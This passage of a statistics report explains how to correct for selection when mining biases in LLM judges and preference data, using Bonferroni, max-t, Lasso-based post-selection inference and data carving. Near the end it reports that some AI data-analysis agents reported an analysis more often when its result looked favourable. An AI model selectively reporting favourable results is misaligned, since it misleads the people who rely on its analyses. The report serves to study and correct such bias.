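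Yang and Chen applied this to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not significant, even assuming no hidden selection. One of the three remaining leads would no longer be significant if the developer had tried three or more variants.

The same reasoning applies to a published judge bias when readers do not know how many features, wordings or prompts the researcher tried. For a judge with 2,000 pairs per feature, a win-rate difference of 6.7 points is 3 standard errors from zero and remains significant at the 5% level if the researcher tried up to 18 features. The limit rises to about 800 features for a difference of 8.9 points and about 89,000 for 11.2 points. Overlap between the features can only raise these limits. The limits hold only if the list of features did not depend on the verdicts. Yang and Chen likewise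 exclude variants that a developer created in response to benchmark results.

### What carries over to bias mining

As in these studies, inflation in bias mining grows with the number of candidates, shrinks with the sample size and is worst when the leading candidates are close together. The amounts of inflation measured on prompts do not carry over directly, because a selection set of 16 questions is tiny compared with most preference datasets, while a bias miner may try hundreds of features and count large effects in either direction.

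Another difference is that every prompt in a comparison is tested on the same questions, whereas some features occur in far more pairs than others. The standard error of the win-rate difference is 2.2 points for a feature with 2,000 informative pairs and 10 points for one with 100. If a researcher ranks features by raw win-rate difference, rare features tend to rank highest by luck. Dividing each difference by its standard error before ranking avoids this.

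Testing similar features can also create more chances for a lucky result than their wording suggests. Yang and Chen found this effect with five versions of one model. The versions' answers to individual questions had a correlation of 0.90, but their leaderboard scores had a correlation of only 0.46, because a small mathematics test with 9% of the questions produced 91% of the chance variation in the score. For judge biases, suppose that 2,000 pairs test "uses lists" and 100 of those pairs also test "uses numbered steps". The chance errors of the two estimates then have a correlation of √(100/2,000), or 0.22. Testing the narrower feature is therefore almost like making a new random draw, even though every response with numbered steps also has a list.

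The direction of the error depends on how the selected figure is used. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that if a developer selects a model for its high score and then tests an update against that score, the update tends to look worse than it is. With a mined bias, the error makes the developer's work look better, because retraining is supposed to reduce the inflated figure. In the earlier example, the true difference was 2.2 points, but the significant results averaged 5.6. If a developer starts from such a result, retrains the judge to no effect and measures the bias again on fresh pairs, the bias would appear to have fallen by 3.4 points on average.

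## Simultaneous intervals: the 32 features of What's In My Human Feedback

Correcting for selection is easiest when the researcher can list every candidate feature without looking at the verdicts. The researcher can then widen all the confidence intervals until they are likely to all contain the true values, and report any of them. This approach suits *What's In My Human Feedback?* well, whose method was the template for bias mining earlier in this report. Its verdicts come from human annotators, but the statistics would be the same for an AI judge.

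### Learning features without the verdicts

Movva and colleagues train a separate sparse autoencoder for each dataset, using the differences between the embeddings of two responses. Each embedding has 1,536 numbers.

1. An encoder turns the 1,536 differences into 32 numbers, one for each component. Each is a weighted sum of the differences.
2. The program sets most of the 32 numbers to zero. It keeps the ones that are largest in either direction, on average four per pair.
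3. A decoder tries to rebuild the 1,536 differences from the few numbers that remain.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the rebuilt differences as close as possible to the originals.

The network can use only about four components to describe each pair, so it does best if each component captures a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as headings in one response and plain paragraphs in the other. The sign of a component shows which response has more of the feature.

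A language model writes five descriptions of each component, each based on a different set of five pairs. The program keeps the description that agrees best with the component on other pairs. Removing features without a reliable description left between 16 and 31 per dataset.

The verdicts play no part in these steps, but they may have slightly influenced the length of the list. Movva and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 components and compared, among other things, how well the features predicted the verdicts. They chose 32 for every dataset, mainly because longer lists were more repetitive. A cautious reader could count all 240 components across the four sizes as candidates, which widens the intervals only a little.

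The verdicts enter properly in the last step, a separate logistic regression for each feature:

P(first response wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the component's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the same function that turns a difference in reward scores into a preference. The coefficient β measures the feature's effect among pairs with the same difference in length. To express the effect as a win-rate difference, Movva and colleagues refit the regression using only which response has more of the feature. They then compute how much the first response's predicted chance of winning changes when it has the feature and the other response doesn't.

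### What the annotators preferred

On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' responses, refusing the request had the largest effect, lowering a response's win rate by 31 points. Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) raised the win rate by 19 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators compare responses written to reflect different values, using prose instead of lists lowered the win rate by 48 points.

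Some preferences conflict between datasets. LMArena users tended to vote against refusals even when the other response was unsafe. But annotators of HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, disliked responses that complied with violent or illegal requests (−14 points).

Movva and colleagues also used the refusal finding to improve a reward model. When trained on the LMArena votes, the model got 8.9% of the questions in a safety test right, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, which raised its score to 46.2%.

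The 32 features capture only part of what sways annotators. When used to predict the verdicts, they achieved on average about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. An interval that accounts for all 32 features gives no information about any other bias.

### How the paper corrected for the number of features

The appendix lists every feature with a reliable description, including those with no significant effect, so readers can see which features the reported ones were chosen from. For each dataset, Movva and colleagues divided 0.05 by the number of features on the list and called an effect significant if its p-value was below that threshold.

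| Dataset | Features tested | p-value threshold | Significant | Largest win-rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 0.0023 | 7 | −31 (refuses the request) |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 0.0016 | 29 | −48 (prose instead of lists) |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 0.0021 | 15 | 14 in either direction (four features) |
| PRISM | 23 | 0.0022 | 13 | +44 (informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply) |
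| Reddit | 25 | 0.0020 | 12 | +31 (concise, direct advice) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 0.0031 | 7 | −34 (fulfils a harmful request) |
| Tulu 3 | 19 | 0.0026 | 15 | +43 (coherent, fluent language) |

Counting only the described features is legitimate, because the check on descriptions does not use the verdicts.

That makes 98 significant effects out of 160. The main text instead reports 47 out of 50, from a second analysis. For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues put the ten features with the largest coefficients into one regression. They had already used the verdicts to choose these features, so the 47 need a stronger correction than the 98.

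The paper does not specify whether the regressions used the pairs that trained the autoencoder or held-out pairs. The autoencoder was trained without the verdicts, so it could not have fitted their noise in either case. The paper also omits the number of pairs in each regression, which is a more serious gap because a reader needs that number to work out a standard error.

### Bonferroni intervals

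The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This limits the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false finding, to 5%. The same correction applies to confidence intervals. With 32 features, each interval may miss its true value with a probability of 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of these 32 probabilities, which is 0.05, however the features overlap.

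So in at least 95% of repetitions, all 32 intervals contain their true values. In those repetitions, the researcher can pick the largest effect, the most surprising one or the one that suits an argument, and its interval will contain the true value. But a Bonferroni interval for 32 features is 1.6 times as wide as an ordinary one, because it extends 3.16 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. Even for 240 features, it extends only 3.7 standard errors.

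The list has to include everything the researcher chose from. Each dataset in the table has its own 5% error rate, so the chance of a false finding among the seven could be as high as about 30%. If a writer picks the most striking effect from all seven, the list has 160 entries and the multiplier is 3.6.

Approximate intervals for LMArena require an estimate of the number of pairs. If a feature distinguishes the responses in n pairs, the standard error of its win-rate difference is about 1/√n, ignoring the adjustment for length. With about 25,000 pairs in total, exactly seven of the 22 reported differences would exceed 3.05 standard errors, the Bonferroni threshold for 22 features, which matches the number of significant features in the paper. This estimate is rough because the reported differences are rounded and the tests may have used each feature's strength as well as its presence.

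| Feature | Reported difference | Estimated pairs with the feature | Standard error | Ordinary 95% interval | Bonferroni interval (22 features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | −31 | 4,000 | 1.6 | −34 to −28 | −36 to −26 |
| Gives terse responses | +5 | 2,250 | 2.1 | +1 to +9 | −1 to +11 |

The dislike of refusals is certainly a real correlation, and selection can have inflated it only slightly, if at all. The preference for terse responses is statistically significant under the ordinary interval but not after correction.

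On the same estimate, about a dozen features would have been significant without the Bonferroni correction, instead of seven. If none of the 22 features had any effect, about one would be significant by chance, so most of the extra five are probably real. The correction makes even one false finding unlikely, but it also misses some small biases.

Widening an interval does not move its centre, so the reported estimate keeps its upward error. The 95% guarantee also holds on average over all possible selections, and Neufeld and colleagues showed that it can fail in the repetitions where the wrong feature ranks first.

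### Using the correlation between features

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst possible pattern of overlap between features. If the errors in the features' estimates are correlated, a smaller multiplier is enough, and the max-t method estimates it from the data. This method can use the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one.

1. Draw as many pairs as the original dataset has, at random and allowing repeats.
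2. Recompute all 32 effects. Subtract the original estimate from each and divide by the standard error.
3. Record the largest of the 32 results, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the value that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below. Use this value in place of 3.16.

Subtracting the original estimates leaves only the chance errors, and the maximum shows how large the worst of them tends to be. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2022) describes a similar method that simulates the errors from a normal distribution with the known or estimated correlations.

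If the 32 estimates all had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the multiplier would be about 3.0, and at 0.9 it would be about 2.5. For a sparse autoencoder, accounting for correlation is likely to narrow the intervals only slightly. Only about four components are active in a typical pair, so different features are mostly estimated from different pairs and their errors are nearly independent. For 32 fully independent estimates, the multiplier is again 3.16 to two decimal places.

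The bootstrap can also account for related pairs. Annotators in Community Alignment saw four responses to each prompt, so two pairs can share a response. Resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs keeps such pairs together and gives more accurate standard errors. A Bonferroni correction would not solve this problem if its standard errors were calculated as though the pairs were independent.

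### Choosing which features share a regression

The 47 features raise a harder problem, because a coefficient's meaning depends on what else is in the regression. The figure of −31 compares refusals with other responses of equal length. If the regression also includes "cautious, noncommittal framing", the coefficient compares responses that are equally long and equally cautious, so its true value is different. There are 646,646 ways to choose ten of the 22 LMArena features, and each feature has a separate coefficient in every set that contains it.

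Correcting for the ten coefficients in the final regression is not enough, because a selection procedure may tend to pick the very models in which an interval misses its target (*Inference post region selection*, 2025). This may have affected the count of 47. For PKU-SafeRLHF, all ten features were significant in the joint regression, although only seven of the 16 had passed when tested separately. Part of the difference may be due to the threshold, which is more lenient for ten tests than for 16. Adjusting for the other nine features can also make a real effect clearer.

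Berk and colleagues solved this problem for ordinary linear regression in *Valid post-selection inference*. Their intervals cover every coefficient in every regression that uses a subset of the available features. With p features there are up to p × 2^(p−1) coefficients, which is 5,120 for ten features and about 69 billion for 32. The guarantee holds whether the researcher chose the features with a formal algorithm, by looking at plots or by dropping one of two similar features afterwards.

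The required multiplier is much smaller than you would expect from these numbers, because the estimates overlap heavily. If the features are uncorrelated, each has the same coefficient in every submodel, so the multiplier is no larger than for 32 separate tests. For correlated features, Zhang gives an upper rate of 0.866√p, or about 4.9 for 32 features, and notes that the multiplier can be much smaller if the researcher considers only submodels with a small share of the features.

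| What the intervals cover, for 32 features | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| One feature chosen in advance | 1.96 |
| All 32 features, errors correlated at 0.9 (max-t) | about 2.5 |
| All 32 features, errors correlated at 0.5 (max-t) | about 3.0 |
| All 32 features, any correlation (Bonferroni) | 3.16 |
| All 32 features in every submodel (Berk and colleagues) | about 3.2 to 4.9 |
| Every weighted combination of the 32 features (Scheffé) | 6.8 |

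No general formula gives the multiplier, so the researcher has to simulate it for each dataset. Berk and colleagues found the simulation accurate only up to about 20 features, and they offer upper bounds for longer lists. They also assume that the outcome has normally distributed errors of equal variance, which a verdict of "won" or "lost" does not have. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) notes that the method then existed only for continuous outcomes.

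*Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) drops the assumption of normal errors. It treats each submodel as an approximation whose coefficients are meaningful even if the model is wrong. A researcher could therefore code each verdict as 0 or 1 and fit a linear regression, whose coefficients are changes in the share of wins.

The same work proves that a weaker guarantee is not enough if researchers can select intervals by any rule. If at least one interval on the list misses its target in more than 5% of repetitions, a researcher who happened to pick an interval that missed each time would report a wrong one just as often. Real researchers do not know which intervals are wrong, so covering the whole list is usually more cautious than their selection requires.

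For LMArena, a simpler option than covering every submodel is to decide in advance to put all 22 features into one regression and apply Bonferroni to its 22 coefficients. The researcher then has no submodel to choose. But strongly overlapping features will have large standard errors, because their effects are hard to separate.

### Leaving out features that could not have won

Bonferroni corrects as much for a feature that had no chance of ranking first as for one that nearly did. Zrnic and Fithian reduce this unnecessary correction with locally simultaneous intervals, which correct only for the features that could plausibly have ranked first. For the largest of m effects, measured with equal standard errors, the method works as follows.

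1. Divide the 5% error allowance into a small part, say 0.25%, and a remainder of 4.75%.
2. Find the multiplier q for simultaneous intervals over all m features at the small error rate.
3. Keep every feature whose measured effect is within 4q standard errors of the largest.
4. Compute a simultaneous interval over the features that remain, using the 4.75%. If the ordinary simultaneous interval over all m features is narrower, use that instead.

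The factor of four allows for errors in two datasets, the one observed and another that the researcher could have drawn. In each, the measured effects may be up to q standard errors from the truth, so each effect could have differed by up to 2q standard errors between the two. A rival effect might have been that much higher and the winning effect that much lower, which would change the gap between them by 4q standard errors.

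Suppose each of the 22 LMArena features had 20,000 informative pairs, so that every standard error was 0.7 points. Then q is 3.86, and the method drops every feature whose effect, ignoring direction, is more than about 11 points smaller than the largest. Only refusals (31 points) and cautious framing (21 points) remain. Correcting for two features instead of 22 lowers the multiplier from 3.05 to 2.26. If only refusals remained, the multiplier would be 1.98, almost the same as for a feature chosen in advance.

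With 2,000 pairs per feature, the cut-off would be about 35 points behind the leading feature. No feature would drop out, so the interval would be the ordinary Bonferroni interval. The method therefore helps most with large datasets in which a few effects are far from the rest.

It can also cover every effect above a threshold fixed in advance, such as all biases of at least 10 points. A feature then counts only if it is within 2q standard errors of the threshold. In Zrnic and Fithian's example of a time series with 1,000 points, these intervals were about 1.5 times narrower than fully simultaneous ones.

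These intervals extend equally far above and below each estimate, although selection pushes the largest estimate upwards. Zrnic and Fithian mention methods that widen only the lower end, but these require independent estimates and do not adapt to how far the largest estimate is ahead of the others.

### When no list exists

All these methods require the researcher to fix a family of questions before anyone sees the verdicts, and to be certain that everything they report will belong to it. The family can be infinite, as in Scheffé's method, which covers all weighted combinations of the 32 features because the researcher can name those features in advance.

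Follow-up questions can easily involve features that the simultaneous intervals don't cover. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that annotators probably disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the prompts. "Mentions sustainability where it is irrelevant" is a new feature, so the intervals for the original 31 don't cover it.

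Movva and colleagues also checked whether the LMArena users' preference for sexual content was merely a dislike of refusals. They first added the refusal feature to the regression, then removed all pairs in which a language model found an explicit refusal. The preference persisted both times. Intervals for every submodel could cover the first check, since it combines two features from the list, but not the second, since the list did not include this change to the dataset.

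The difficulty is greatest when a language model reads the results and writes new hypotheses. A simultaneous interval could cover every sentence the model might write, but for the ten-word sentences considered earlier, it would extend about 12 standard errors to either side, so only a very large bias would be detected. The researcher would also have to fix in advance the vocabulary, the maximum length and the procedure for deciding which responses fit a sentence. If the model can change that procedure after seeing results, the same sentence can stand for many different features, and counting sentences no longer gives a valid multiplier.

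## Conditional selective inference: features picked from judge verdicts

Conditional selective inference corrects only for the choice a researcher made, whereas simultaneous intervals protect against every choice the researcher might have made from a list. It tests a feature on the same data used to select it, but compares the result only with datasets that would have led to the same selection. The study by Wedgwood and colleagues is a good case for learning the method because one of its feature-extraction methods uses the judges' verdicts to pick 32 features from 128.

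### Five ways to extract features

Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to judge 27,734 pairs of responses that humans had already judged, taken from Community Alignment, LMArena and PRISM. They left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, because a judge would mostly reward correctness on those. Each judge agreed with the human annotators on about 70% of pairs and with the other judges on about 82%.

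They then compared five methods, each of which produces 32 features.

- Differential PCA applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embedding differences vary most.
- The differential SAE is the sparse autoencoder of Movva and colleagues, trained here on all three datasets together.
- The Lasso variant trains a larger sparse autoencoder with 128 components. The Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, then picks the 32 components that best predict a judge's verdicts.
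- Supervised PCA first trains a neural network to predict the verdicts, then applies principal component analysis to the network's last internal layer.
- The supervised SAE trains a sparse autoencoder on that same layer.

The table shows how many of the 32 features had a reliable description and how well all 32 together predicted each judge's verdicts. The prediction score is the probability that a regression on the features ranks a random pair that the first response won above a random pair that the first response lost. Random guessing would score 0.5.

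| Method | Verdicts shape the features | Reliable descriptions | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential PCA | No | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Differential SAE | No | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Differential SAE + Lasso | Yes | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | Yes | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised SAE | Yes | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

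The supervised methods predict far better, but people can interpret few of their features. Some of their lead may come from selection. Training stopped when the network's predictions on held-out pairs stopped improving, and Wedgwood and colleagues do not specify whether the scores in the table come from the same pairs.

### Where the reported biases come from

Wedgwood and colleagues measured two well-known biases directly from the verdicts, without mining for features. All three judges favoured the response shown second, which Claude chose in 61% of pairs, and GPT-5.1 preferred responses from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. The study's mined biases all come from the differential SAE, which does not use the verdicts, and not from the Lasso variant.

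The judges were harder than people on responses that comply with harmful or inappropriate requests. For GPT-5.1 and Claude, the win-rate difference for these responses was about six points lower than for human annotators. On sensitive requests more generally, only Claude differed notably from people, with a win-rate difference about four points lower. All three judges favoured concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the opposite. Responses about personal growth and resilience, as opposed to emotions and empathy, did at least seven points better with people than with any judge. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 preferred formal procedures to self-help such as surveillance or lawsuits, with a win-rate difference about 16 points higher than that of Reddit users.

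According to the appendix, Wedgwood and colleagues estimated each of these effects as Movva and colleagues did, using a separate logistic regression that adjusts only for the difference in word count. The main text describes the other features as held constant, but the regressions do not include them. An apparent preference for concreteness could therefore partly be a preference for something that often accompanies it, such as lists.

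The uncertainty estimates are 90% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples. They do not account for the number of features, or for the fact that Wedgwood and colleagues chose the features in the main figure because people and judges differed on them.

The study's Bonferroni-corrected p-values come from a fidelity test, which checks whether the description of a feature fits that feature. After GPT-5.1 described a feature, GPT-5 mini read 100 other pairs of responses and decided which response in each pair fitted the description better. The p-value tests whether these decisions match the feature more often than chance would explain. Showing that the feature sways the judge would require a preference test. The same 18 features would have passed the fidelity test with the same p-values even if all three judges had chosen responses at random.

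Since the verdicts did not influence these 18 features, the Bonferroni correction is enough for testing the gaps between people and judges. By a rough calculation, a gap must be about six points to pass. About four of the 32 components are active in a typical pair, so the average feature has about 3,500 informative pairs and its win-rate difference has a standard error of 1.7 points. If a judge and the annotators agree on 70% of pairs, the gap between them has a standard error of 1.9 points. With 18 features and three judges there are 54 gaps, so the correction requires each gap to be at least 3.3 standard errors. The four-point gap is too small, the six-point gaps are borderline and the seven-point gaps pass.

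### A threshold on the z-score

The Lasso variant needs a different treatment because it uses the verdicts to select features. A simple threshold also does this and is easier to follow.

Suppose a program tests a feature only if its z-score exceeds 2.5 in either direction. One feature has a z-score of 3.0, which with 2,000 pairs is a win-rate difference of 6.7 points. The ordinary p-value is 0.0027. But a feature with no effect passes the threshold in only 1.24% of datasets, and the program would not have tested it in the others. Among the datasets in which it passes, the share with a z-score of at least 3.0 is

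0.0027 / 0.0124 = 0.22.

A result of 3.0 is therefore quite ordinary for a feature that has already passed 2.5.

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, state the principle as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." They describe the data as arriving in two stages, the first revealing only whether the feature passed the threshold and the second revealing its exact value. Passing is not evidence of an effect, because the researcher used it to decide what to test. The evidence has to come from an exact value that would be surprising even for a feature that passed without having any effect. In their example, the threshold is 1, and an ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false positive for 16% of the features that pass without having any effect. Raising the cut-off for significance from 1.96 to 2.41 brings this back to 5%. With a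 threshold of 2.5, the cut-off has to be 3.42.

A confidence interval comes from inverting the test, which means repeating it for every possible true effect and keeping the values it does not reject. The table gives the results in standard errors. The last column applies if the researcher also conditions on the direction of the effect and so counts only datasets with a z-score above +2.5.

| Observed z-score | Ordinary p-value | Conditional p-value | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional interval | Conditional interval, direction also fixed |
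|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.009 | 0.75 | 0.6 to 4.6 | −0.6 to 3.6 | −34 to 3.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.003 | 0.22 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −0.3 to 4.8 | −4.5 to 4.8 |
| 4.0 | 0.00006 | 0.005 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.2 to 6.0 | 1.2 to 6.0 |
| 5.0 | 0.0000006 | 0.00005 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 2.9 to 7.0 | 2.9 to 7.0 |

The correction is severe just above the threshold and almost disappears two or three standard errors beyond it.

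The same arithmetic works when a researcher reports the feature with the largest z-score. Neufeld and colleagues explain that if the estimates are independent, the second-largest z-score replaces the threshold. If the largest z-score is 3.0 and the second-largest is 2.9, the conditional p-value is 0.72.

### From the threshold to the Lasso

The Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

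½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|,

where yᵢ is the verdict on pair i and xᵢⱼ is the strength of feature j in that pair. The first part measures how badly the regression fits the verdicts. The second makes every non-zero coefficient costly, so the Lasso keeps a feature only if it improves the fit enough to pay for itself. A larger λ leaves fewer features.

If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the Lasso keeps feature j exactly when the absolute value of Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ exceeds λ, so selection is again a threshold rule. When features are correlated, the threshold for each feature depends on the rest of the data. For example, "uses headings" adds little once "uses bullet points" is in the regression.

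In *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016) showed how to find that value in five steps.

1. Run the Lasso and record which features it keeps and whether each coefficient is positive or negative.
2. Write down the conditions under which the Lasso gives this result. For fixed features and signs, all of them are linear inequalities in the verdicts.
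3. Choose one feature and separate the data into its estimated effect and a remainder that is independent of that estimate. Keep the remainder fixed.
4. Work out how far the estimate could move before it broke one of the inequalities. This gives a lower limit a and an upper limit b, either of which may be infinite.
5. Compare the estimate with a normal distribution cut off at a and b, called a truncated normal distribution.

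If the true effect is μ and the standard error is σ, the probability of an estimate no larger than x is

F(x) = [Φ((x − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ)] / [Φ((b − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ)].

The 95% interval consists of all values of μ for which F(x) lies between 0.025 and 0.975. It has conditional coverage, so its 95% coverage also holds among the repetitions in which the Lasso picks these particular features. In an example with data from diabetes patients, the Lasso picked four variables. The correction barely changed the intervals for the strong effects, but one of the four variables was no longer significant.

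The researcher must choose which effect to estimate. The usual target is a feature's coefficient in a regression on all the selected features, but the method works for any weighted sum of the outcomes. A plain win-rate difference is such a sum, so the researcher could use the Lasso to choose features and still report the effects in percentage points.

In the Lasso variant, a researcher who wants exactly 32 features will usually have to adjust the penalty λ to the verdicts, but Lee and colleagues assume that λ is fixed in advance. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to procedures that add features one at a time, including forward stepwise regression, and to the steps of the Lasso as its penalty falls. A researcher could therefore fix the number of steps instead of the penalty.

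Dropping features that fail the fidelity test requires no further correction. But if, say, 17 features remain and a researcher picks the most striking one, the 17 conditional p-values need a correction such as Bonferroni.

Because the 128 features came from the text alone, a Bonferroni correction for all of them is a simpler alternative. It gives valid intervals for their separate win-rate differences, extending about 3.5 standard errors to either side. It does not provide conditional coverage or cover coefficients in a regression whose other features the Lasso chose.

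### Long intervals after a close call

The interval from −34 to 3.6 in the table above is too wide to be useful, and such intervals are not rare. When a z-score is just above the selection cutoff of 2.5, many true effects could explain it. A strongly negative effect would almost never produce a z-score above 2.5, but when it did, the z-score would be only just above 2.5. The data therefore cannot distinguish a strongly negative effect from a small positive one.

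*On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* (Kivaranovic and Leeb, 2018) proves that the expected length of these intervals is infinite whenever the researcher conditions on both the selected features and their signs. A typical interval can still be short, but the 99.9th percentile of length is about ten times the 99th.

Conditioning on less shortens the intervals. Selecting features whose estimates pass a threshold in either direction leaves both very high and very low estimates possible, and a bound by Kivaranovic and Leeb then limits the interval's length to 8.9 standard errors. For the Lasso, conditioning on less means allowing every combination of signs compatible with the selected features. With 32 features, that is about 4.3 billion (2³²) combinations to check. Even then, Kivaranovic and Leeb found in simulations that the expected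 length was usually infinite unless the Lasso kept almost all of the features or almost none.

A researcher can go further and condition on the selection of the feature being tested without conditioning on which others were selected. Terada and Shimodaira (2019), in *Selective inference after feature selection via multiscale bootstrap*, do this by rerunning the selection on data resampled at several noise levels and extrapolating from the results. Their method also conditions on the sign of the tested feature, but ignoring the rest of the selected set makes the test more powerful. It works with almost any feature selection algorithm and takes about as much computation as an ordinary bootstrap.

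### Verdicts that are only won or lost

Lee and colleagues' formulas assume normally distributed outcomes with a known variance, but a verdict can take only two values. With many pairs, the estimated effects are still close to normal. However, a conditional p-value is a ratio of two small tail probabilities, and the normal approximation is least accurate in the tails.

For a feature with 100 pairs, an absolute z-score above 2.5 means at least 63 wins or at least 63 losses, and one of 3.0 means 65 of either. If the feature has no effect, the exact probabilities of results at least this extreme are 0.0120 and 0.0035, so the conditional p-value is 0.29, while the normal approximation gives 0.22. The error is much smaller with thousands of pairs, but a mined list usually includes some rare features with few pairs.

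Statisticians have adapted the method to logistic regression, but only with approximations. Umezu and Takeuchi (2019), in *Selective Inference via Marginal Screening for High Dimensional Classification*, note that one earlier approach could test only whether all coefficients were zero, and that another was justified only if the number of candidate features stayed fixed as the data grew. That condition is reasonable for 128 features and 27,734 pairs. Their own method covers marginal screening, which keeps the features that are individually most strongly associated with the outcome. Researchers who look for biases by ranking features one by one do much the same, so this may suit them better than the Lasso.

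All these methods also require an exact description of how the data led to the selection. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, point out that the researcher must know precisely how likely each possible dataset was to lead to the reported question. If this is completely unknown, the researcher cannot use the data to separate a real effect from the effect of selection. A researcher who looked through some plots, dropped two features that seemed redundant and reworded a third has no such description.

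### Adding noise and data carving

One way to avoid very long intervals is to make the selection depend less on the data. Tian and Taylor (2015), in *Selective inference with a randomized response*, add random noise before selecting and then test on the original data. They show that this makes the tests more powerful and that normal approximations also work for non-normal data.

In the threshold example, suppose the program adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each z-score before comparing it with 2.5. A feature with no effect then passes in 7.7% of datasets. It both passes and has an original z-score of at least 3.0 in 0.21% of datasets. The conditional p-value for a z-score of 3.0 is therefore 0.0021 / 0.077, or 0.027, compared with 0.22 without noise. The p-value is smaller because passing a noisy threshold gives less information about the original z-score, which leaves more information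 for the test.

The noise makes the selection worse. More features without an effect pass the threshold (7.7% instead of 1.2%), and some real biases miss it by chance. Two researchers with the same data may also test different features. But Neufeld and colleagues report that a very small amount of noise is enough to shorten the intervals drastically.

Selecting on a random half of the pairs is another way to add noise. The z-score from that half, multiplied by √2, equals the z-score from all the pairs plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Data splitting tests the feature on the other half only. Data carving, a method named by Fithian and colleagues, tests it on all the pairs but compares the result only with datasets whose selection half would have led to the same selection. It therefore also uses the information left in the selection half after selection. If the program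 requires a z-score of 1.77 in the selection half, a z-score of 3.0 over all the pairs has a conditional p-value of 0.027, the same as in the example with noise.

Both methods still need the probability of selection for every dataset that might have occurred. This is easy to calculate when a threshold selects the features, but may be impossible when a complicated program does.

### Rerunning a black box

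If the researcher cannot calculate the probability of selection, they can estimate it by rerunning the selection program. Markovic, Taylor and Taylor (2019), in *Inference after black box selection*, do this for one selected feature at a time.

1. Split the data into the feature's estimated effect and an independent remainder, as Lee and colleagues do.
2. Replace the estimated effect with many other values and leave the remainder unchanged.
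3. Run the whole selection program on each altered dataset and record whether it picks the feature again.
4. Fit a curve s(x) to these answers, giving the probability of selection when the estimate is x.
5. Multiply the normal density of the estimate by s(x), rescale it so that the total probability is 1, and compute p-values and intervals from the result.

For a fixed threshold, s(x) jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and the result is the truncated normal distribution. With added noise, s(x) rises gradually.

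Gunsilius and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI agents that analyse data. They reset the agent after it has finished and let it repeat the work on random subsamples. The code that the agent wrote for its original analysis gives a p-value for each subsample, which shows whether that analysis looked favourable there. They then compute a selection multiplier,

λ = (how often the agent picks the analysis when it looks favourable) / (how often it picks the analysis overall).

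By Bayes' rule, the conditional p-value is λ times the original one. With the threshold of 2.5, a feature with a z-score of at least 3.0 always passes and a feature with no effect passes in 1.24% of datasets, so λ is 1/0.0124, or about 80. Multiplying the original p-value of 0.0027 by λ gives 0.22 again.

Real agents had much smaller multipliers. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when it looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%.

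The method requires the researcher to fix the prompt before seeing the data and not to steer the agent with comments on intermediate results, because nobody can reset and rerun the researcher. The agent's selection behavior must also stabilize as the dataset grows.

### When a language model proposes the features

Suppose a language model reads pairs with a judge's verdicts and lists features that seem to separate winners from losers. The inequalities of Lee and colleagues do not apply here, because no formula describes which verdicts would have led the model to list "sounds confident".

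The method of Markovic and colleagues is also hard to apply. It changes an estimated effect by small amounts, but the model reads individual verdicts, which the researcher can only flip or leave alone. Rerunning the model on subsamples, as Gunsilius and colleagues do, avoids this problem, but the model will rarely write exactly the same sentence twice. The researcher therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when two descriptions count as the same feature. If the rule is strict, the probability of selection may be too low to estimate. If the model proposes a feature in 1% of runs, estimating that share to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 runs. If the rule is loose, the correction ignores the choice between similar wordings, even though those wordings can produce quite different results on the same pairs.

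Data carving has the same difficulty, because it needs the probability that the model would have proposed the feature from a different first half of the data.

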